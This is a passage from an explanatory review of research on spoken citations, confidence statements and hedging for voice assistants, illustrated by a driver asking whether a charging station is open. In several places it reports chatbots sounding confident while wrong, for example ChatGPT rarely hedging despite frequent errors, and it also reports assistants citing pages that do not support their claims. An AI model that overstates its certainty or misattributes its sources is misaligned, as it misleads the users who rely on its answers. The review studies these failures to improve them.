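| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or links, wrong answers were more convincing than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but when the links came with an explanation, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

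Part of the benefit seems to come from opening the links, which a listener can't do when a source is only named aloud. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. Most people never opened one, and because people chose whether to click, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

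The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Other researchers have tested what happens when the links are poor.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of US adults as part of an experiment with 4,927 people. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

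In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT whatever they liked and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long, about the length of a spoken reply. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so if the effect carries over to speech, naming a single source could be enough to raise trust.

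For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. In their statistical model, a relevant citation raised trust by about 0.39 points and a random one by about 0.13. So people could somewhat tell the difference, although they looked at the citations for fewer than one answer in ten.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Search Arena*, using about 12,000 votes from a public website where people compared two AI answers to their own question. In a sample of 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but the link was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

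People sometimes do judge citations by their quality. In *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. But someone looking for papers has more reason to care about references than a driver who mostly just wants to find a charger.

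These results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Aral, like Ding's team, measured trust, while Kim's team measured whether people agreed with right or wrong answers. Citations can raise trust just by being present, but they help people catch errors mainly when they lead to good evidence and someone looks at it. A source named aloud can still raise trust, but it gives the listener no link to follow. Naming a source aloud could therefore do more harm than good when the source doesn't support the answer.

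Naming a source aloud may not raise trust. In experiments by Gaiser and Utz, listeners found answers without a source about as credible as answers from a reputable one. If that is typical, naming a reputable source would make little difference to whether listeners believe an answer, and naming sources would be useful only when it shows that a source is weak.

### How often the cited page supports the answer

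At present, assistants don't cite supporting pages consistently enough for a spoken source name to be worth trusting. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests on the companies' models. They broke each answer into separate claims and had an AI model check the claims against the cited pages.

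The link directly after a claim supported it only 30 to 46 percent of the time. The other claims were not necessarily false, since the support was often on another page cited in the same answer, or on one the assistant had found but not cited. The researchers found no support on any of these pages for at least 15 to 20 percent of claims, and those claims were less accurate on average. Invented links were rare, at 1 to 2 percent.

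An assistant that reads out the source attached to a claim could name the wrong source even when the claim is true. For example, a driver might hear "according to the operator" when the opening hours came from a forum.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models cited their sources in long research reports. For the leading companies' models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. When one citation followed several sentences, the researchers counted it as the source for all of them, which may have made the models look worse than they were.

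The pages supported more of the models' claims when the models searched less. With only two searches or other tool calls, the pages supported about 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. At 150 calls, this fell to 17 and 58 percent. A question about opening hours needs only a quick search, so the higher figures, which still leave about one claim in five unsupported, are probably the better guide for the driver.

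Older results for AI search tools are in the same range. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 40 and 68 percent of the tools' citations were accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models told to cite their sources did so in 85 to 98 percent of answers, but the models that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate.

In one test, Google's AI summaries became more accurate while their citations got worse. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article republished by the Miami Herald, describes how the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. In February, about 40 of every 100 answers were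 both correct and fully supported by their links.

Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, and that AI can make mistakes. "Fully supported" is a strict standard, too. The Washington University researchers checked individual claims instead of whole answers and found far fewer problems.

One of Oumi's examples shows that an answer can list sources and still be wrong. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The first of the summary's three links was a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, the second was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A listener who heard "according to Wikipedia, 1987" couldn't have noticed this conflict, which a reader could have found by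 opening the article.

A good source doesn't guarantee a good answer. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's summary stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him as a member. If a voice assistant had named that source aloud, the answer would have sounded almost official.

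### One sentence, with more on request

The simplest way to adapt citations for speech is to follow the answer with one sentence of evidence and the name of its source, as in "Yes. The operator's website lists the Morton chargers as open 24 hours a day." This has the best experimental support of any proposal, which comes from González and colleagues. However, they always gave the evidence together with the article's title and the system's confidence, so they didn't test how much the source's name contributes by itself.

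The quoted sentence can be irrelevant, like the one about Saint Anthony, or come from a page that contradicts it, as in Alexa's answers. A system could reduce both risks by checking, before it speaks, that the sentence answers the question and matches the page. It would also have to stop the voice model from paraphrasing the sentence, because naming the source could make a distorted version more convincing.

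Naming the source is most useful when the source is poor. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain ranked himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs in a blog post, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI repeated the ranking. The answer "According to Thomas Germain's website, the best is Thomas Germain" would have shown listeners that the ranking was a joke.

An assistant could keep answers short by giving one sentence first and offering more on request. González and colleagues suggest this, and some of their participants wanted extra detail when the system was unsure, but the experiment didn't test it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a similar approach on screen, with citations that unfold in small steps from a short excerpt to the evidence behind it. In a lab study, people who used these citations wrote better corrections of AI-generated claims than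 people who questioned the papers with a chat tool.

With a spoken answer, listeners have to think to ask for more evidence. The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a reassuring first sentence could discourage them from asking, even when the answer is wrong and they most need the evidence. When a wrong answer came without explanation or links, 65 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, but with an explanation only 28 percent did.

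When the driver asks for more, the same assistant also chooses what to read out. Asking can help the driver discover that the evidence is about the supermarket and not the chargers, but it won't reveal a sentence that the assistant left out.

### Links on a phone and screens beside the speaker

An assistant could instead send its links to the user's phone. The user could then inspect the pages but, as with a saved transcript, this helps only with answers that can wait. The pages may also be unreliable, and people rarely open links even when they are looking at them on a screen.

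Some people may not trust the links. In *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, Kang and Rau (2025) tested voice assistant answers with different combinations of pictures, text and links. The 300 participants were split equally among children aged 6 to 11, adults aged 22 to 59 and adults aged 66 to 79. A person behind the scenes controlled the assistant. The younger adults trusted all the forms. The older adults trusted pictures and text more than links because they worried about online scams, and many children distrusted links because their parents had warned them.

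That caution is sensible, because many scams begin with a message containing an unexpected link. Checking a pharmacy's opening hours isn't worth teaching older people to tap on such links. Showing the sources in the assistant's own app, next to the saved question, should be safer. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show how often people of any age would have opened the links or whether they would have caught more errors.

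At home, a screen beside the speaker could show the evidence while the assistant talks. This might help, since González and colleagues found that people did best when they could read the long passage, but those people only read. Cohn and colleagues found that adding a voice to written answers made the answers seem more accurate, so some of the advantage of reading might disappear when the assistant also speaks.

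Layout matters too. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of showing citations in a chatbot with a version that had none. The designs made little difference to how credible people found the answers, but a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with the claims, which helps if the claims are true. A row of familiar logos on a kitchen display could have the same effect even if no one reads the sources, so it would be better to show the sentence that supports the answer, with the key words highlighted. In the study by González and colleagues, 40 percent of the comments on the long written passages asked for highlighting.

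Showing sources on a screen doesn't help someone who is washing dishes with their back to it. Apple's rules also prohibit showing them on the screen in CarPlay.

### A second source

In the experiment by González and colleagues, between 20 and 45 percent of participants who received evidence and gave useful feedback wanted more than one source. An assistant could look for a second page before answering and say whether it agrees with the first. For example, "The operator and the supermarket both list it as open all night" takes only a few seconds to hear.

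Agreement between two web pages is stronger evidence if the pages are independent, but the driver hears the same sentence whether they are or not. Suppose each page has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shop is open. If the errors are independent, both pages will be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is then 1 in 82, or about 1.2 percent. If the second page copied its hours from the first, they will always agree, and the chance of an error is still 10 percent.

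Assistants are not well placed to find independent pages. Amani and colleagues found that ten websites supplied 21 percent of ChatGPT's search results and 32 percent of Grok's, with Reddit and YouTube near the top of both lists. For a rural charging station, every directory may copy the same original source. The assistant would have to work out where each page got its information and say "I found only the operator's page" when that is true.

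A second source is probably most useful when it disagrees. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 83 percent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70 percent when it contradicted itself. In one case, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. To notice the contradiction, a listener would have to divide one number by the other in their head while the assistant kept talking.

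The assistant should therefore point out a conflict instead of leaving it in the details. "The operator lists the chargers as open all night, but the supermarket says its car park closes at ten" gives the driver a specific reason to phone. None of these experiments tested a spoken warning like this. The assistant also can't warn about a conflict it misses. For example, the summary that gave the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum linked to a page containing both dates.

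## Saying how sure the system is

An assistant can also tell the driver how likely its answer is to be right. "Yes, it's open all night, and I'm 90 percent sure" takes only a second longer to say than a plain yes, and it could help the driver decide whether to phone the station. But the figure has to be roughly accurate, and the driver has to understand it.

### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the model's confidence from the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This works less well for answers in ordinary sentences, because the probabilities also reflect the wording. For example, "Yes" could get a low probability only because the same answer could also start with "The station is". Companies also often withhold these probabilities from outside developers.

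Another method is to ask the system the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If the system answers seven times out of ten that a station is open all night and three times that the station closes at 10 p.m., its confidence in the first answer is 70 percent. This takes ten times the computing, and it measures how consistent the answers are rather than whether they are true. If the station's listing is out of date, all ten answers may repeat its mistake.

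The easiest method is to have the model output a confidence level with its answer, as a percentage or a hedge such as "probably". However, this level may not match the model's internal probabilities.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared these methods on 23 small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were the most accurate guide, followed by repeated answers, hedges and, last, stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, and sometimes fell below 25 percent on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. When some of the models answered freely, without options, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities.

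### How to measure calibration

One answer can't show whether "90 percent" was the right figure. Testers therefore collect many answers, group them by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with the share that were right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
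| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × gap)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A perfectly calibrated system would score zero.

A low calibration error isn't enough to make the confidence useful. An assistant that was right 70 percent of the time and always claimed to be 70 percent sure would have no calibration error, but the driver couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50 percent is no better than chance.

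### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, applied both measures to a range of models. To score hedges, they trained a small program on people's ratings of how confident different phrases sounded. These are the results for two leading models of the time on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

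| Model and instruction | Calibration error | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no instruction | 47 points | 50% |
| GPT-5, told to hedge when unsure | 47 points | 53% |
| GPT-5, asked for a percentage | 43 points | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no instruction | 54 points | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hedge when unsure | 20 points | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a percentage | 49 points | 49% |

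GPT-5's stated confidence had an error of 43 points, so answers it gave at 90 percent confidence might be right less than half the time. It still gave right answers a higher percentage than wrong ones in 72 percent of comparisons. A developer could therefore test the model on many questions and work out how often its "90 percent" answers are right.

An instruction to hedge greatly improved Claude's calibration but did almost nothing for GPT-5's, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction will work. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer did improve its calibration, but the delay could be a problem for voice assistants, which have to reply quickly.

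Models look worse on hard questions. GPT-5 mini had an error of 34 points on SimpleQA when told to hedge, but 21 on an easier set. Both models in the table are also more than a year old. In tests by Artificial Analysis, newer models guessed between 4 and 59 percent of the time when they didn't know the answer, but that rate doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence is accurate.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) measured calibration errors of up to 44 percent in five commercial models. In some cases, the models' confident and doubtful wording matched their accuracy perfectly, but in others they sounded more confident when they were less accurate. The paper also describes a *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67 percent of the time, but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses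 and never declined to answer.

### What people take a hedge to mean

People can misunderstand even an accurate hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean a chance of anywhere from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even when the two were equally common.

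Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages how confident various phrases sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers rated weak hedges as more confident than most others did, and Japanese speakers rated strong statements as less confident. Only seven to ten people rated the phrases in each language, so these differences are uncertain.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on behaviour. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it opened with different phrases. They did so 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84 percent after "I am sure it's". Few people would expect "fairly sure" to be more convincing than "pretty sure", and the order could be chance. But an assistant that switches between such phrases for variety may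 change what people do, even though the switch isn't meant to signal anything.

Percentages seem more exact, but people disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. She would take "90 percent sure" as a reason not to phone the station.

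### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of them. Everyone could look things up.

For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

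| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which a company selling an assistant is likely to notice.

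Rejecting more answers at random would not have improved people's accuracy, because half of the AI's answers were right. In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

Since the hedges were placed at random, people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people used their own internet search for 34 percent of their final answers when the AI had hedged, compared with 23 percent when it hadn't. A driver who hears "I'm not sure, but" can't do that search, so random hedges would help much less in the car.

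A confidence figure can help listeners catch errors without looking anything up, if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In a study by González and colleagues, listeners who couldn't search for answers improved their error detection from 57 to 68 percent when they heard the system's confidence.

### Labels, percentages and marked passages

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 79 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. The researchers then tested several ways of showing confidence in an experiment with 5,151 US adults.

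Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots added a label ("high" or "low" confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree". Others had source icons alone, or nothing added.

People rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and those labeled low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. The label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so a "high" label on an answer that gives the wrong dose would make people trust it slightly more.

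All of these effects were small, and ratings often didn't differ from those for a plain answer. After the researchers told participants whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but a wrong answer reduced trust by 1.4 points. Trust fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong. This fits older research on human speakers, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, in which confident people lost credibility when they proved wrong, while trust in people who hedged lasted better.

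The experiment measured only people's opinions of a screenshot. On decisions, Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct responses. A driver who rejects a correct answer could end up taking a needless detour.

Marking the doubtful part of an answer can still save effort. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people tried both this tool and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each time, they could check only five statements before passing the text on to a teammate.

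| Average per person | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements with no error, of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and time were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. The tool helped people find claims worth checking, but it may not have helped them decide whether those claims were true.

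Marking some sentences also discouraged people from reading the rest. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that the tool hadn't marked. The same could happen with a spoken answer. If the assistant says, "The site is open all night, but I'm less sure about the chargers," the driver knows to ask the operator about the chargers, but may stop wondering whether the site is open.

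### Doubt in the sound of a voice

People often reveal doubt by how they speak. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), a paper on detecting hesitancy in human speech, lists the typical signs. Unsure speakers take longer to start, pause more, speak more slowly and often end on a rising pitch. Their voices also tend to be quieter or less steady.

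A voice assistant could use the same signs, which would add little or nothing to the length of an answer. But Tao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current methods for expressing a model's uncertainty did not capture cues such as intonation, pitch and hesitation. *MetaFaith* (2025) comes close with a written instruction that lets a model include fillers such as "uh", but only when they match its actual confidence.

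Such cues would be easy to misread, so stating uncertainty in words is safer for anything important. A pause before "yes" could mean that the assistant is unsure, that it is waiting for a search, or that the phone has a poor signal. A rising pitch may just be part of a friendly voice. A driver can't hear a slight tremor over road noise.

Changes in sound have worked somewhat better for the narrower task of helping people notice that a speech recogniser has misheard them. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people read sentences aloud. Google's recogniser transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. Participants then judged whether it matched what they had said.

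| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Always at normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| A beep first when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences worked significantly better than slowing all of them, but not significantly better than normal speed (p = 0.1), so the five-point advantage over normal speed may be due to chance. The beep took an extra second and brought no improvement. Participants' opinions did not match these results, since slightly more of them found errors easy to spot with constant slow playback (92 percent) than with selective slowing (86 percent).

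The recogniser's confidence was an imperfect guide to its errors. In a pilot, the threshold the researchers chose flagged 85 percent of the sentences with errors, but also a quarter of those without.

This could help with the name of the charging station. If the recogniser's confidence is low, the assistant could slow down on "Norton", and the driver, who said "Morton", would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. It would help less with the opening hours, because the driver doesn't know the right answer.

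### Repeating the question and adding a disclaimer

*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested two other spoken safeguards. Thirty-two people each read four questions about medicines to four simulated voice assistants. All of the advice they received was harmful in the circumstances described. In one case, a person taking a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant listed common painkillers, including aspirin.

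Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question, either correctly or in a garbled form based on real recognition errors. Half the time, it followed the advice with a disclaimer that this was no substitute for seeing a doctor. Participants then described what they would do.

| What people heard | Would follow the advice | Would contact a health professional |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeated correctly | 33 of 64 | Not reported |
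| Question garbled | 21 of 64 | Not reported |
| With the disclaimer | Not reported | 19 of 64 |
| Without the disclaimer | Not reported | 4 of 64 |

The disclaimer had a clear effect, but even with it, 45 of 64 responses didn't involve contacting a professional. People were also describing what they would do in an imaginary situation, and actually calling a doctor takes more effort.

Repeating the question helped when it exposed a misunderstanding, but people who heard their question repeated correctly were more likely to accept the harmful advice (p = 0.04, apparently on a one-sided test). One participant felt that the assistant had understood the full question and so was able to answer it. In the same way, "You asked about Morton station" rules out Norton but doesn't show whether the opening hours are right. An assistant could add where the hours came from, so that the driver doesn't trust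 them just because the assistant heard the question correctly.

### When to say "I don't know"

Sometimes an assistant is so unsure that it would do better not to answer. A simple rule can show where to draw the line. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

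Answering does more good than harm on average only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the good of a right one. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 3, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only above |
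|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The first row describes a test that counts only right answers. Guessing costs nothing there, so a model that always guesses will do best.

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether the user catches it. Suppose the penalty for acting on a wrong answer is 9 points, but someone at a desk, with links on the screen, catches two-thirds of wrong answers before acting. The average penalty for a wrong answer is then 3 points, ignoring the time spent checking, and the threshold is 75 percent. For a driver who can't check anything, the penalty stays at 9, so the threshold should be 90 percent. The same model should therefore decline to answer more often in the car than on a laptop, even for the same question.

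Declining too often also has drawbacks. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gets 100 questions. Its confidence is 95 percent for 40 of its answers, 85 percent for 20, and 60 percent for the other 40.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if k = 3 | Score if k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 79 | 21 | 0 | 16 | −110 |
| 75% | 55 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 32 | 20 |

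Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 percent prevents three wrong answers but withholds 17 right ones. This lowers the score when k is 3 and raises it when k is 9.

In practice, declining to answer also has drawbacks. A driver who hears "I don't know" might pick up the phone to search, or take a 20-minute detour to a station that is certain to be open. If declining loses s points, the threshold drops to (k − s)/(1 + k). With k at 3 and s at 1, the threshold is 50 percent instead of 75. An assistant can reduce the inconvenience by offering a next step, such as "I can't confirm the hours. Shall I call the station?"

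The rule also works only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. If a model's stated confidence is 90 percent but it is right only 60 percent of the time, it will answer when k is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. With errors as large as those in the SimpleQA test, developers would have to correct the model's figures before relying on them. They would also have to choose k, which is hard because the stakes often depend on facts the model doesn't have, such as how low the driver's battery is.

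### Why hedging everything doesn't work

One objection to warnings is that people will stop listening to them. Some participants in the study by Bickmore and colleagues said that if every answer came with a disclaimer, they would stop taking the disclaimers seriously and might stop using the assistant. One thought the disclaimer stated the obvious, and another assumed it was there to protect the company. Several complained that it made the spoken answer longer and harder to follow.

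The objection is right about constant hedging, which would be uninformative even if people listened to every word. Suppose that ten of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges all 100, a hedged answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the same as any other answer, so the driver learns nothing from the hedge. If it hedges only 15, including seven of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 47 percent chance of being wrong, and an unhedged answer has a chance of less than 4 percent. The driver then has good reason to phone the station if the answer is hedged, and to drive on if it isn't.

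But selective hedging only helps if the model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Without instructions, GPT-5's wording separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. Hedges placed that way would lead drivers to check wrong answers no more often than right ones, and would make the unhedged errors sound more reliable than they are.

A hedge is also more useful if it gives a reason. One participant in the study by Mei and colleagues complained about labels that marked a sentence as doubtful without showing what was in doubt. "I'm 70 percent sure it's open" has the same problem. "The supermarket is open all night, but I couldn't find separate hours for the chargers" is only slightly longer, doesn't depend on a calibrated percentage, and gives the driver a specific question to ask the operator.
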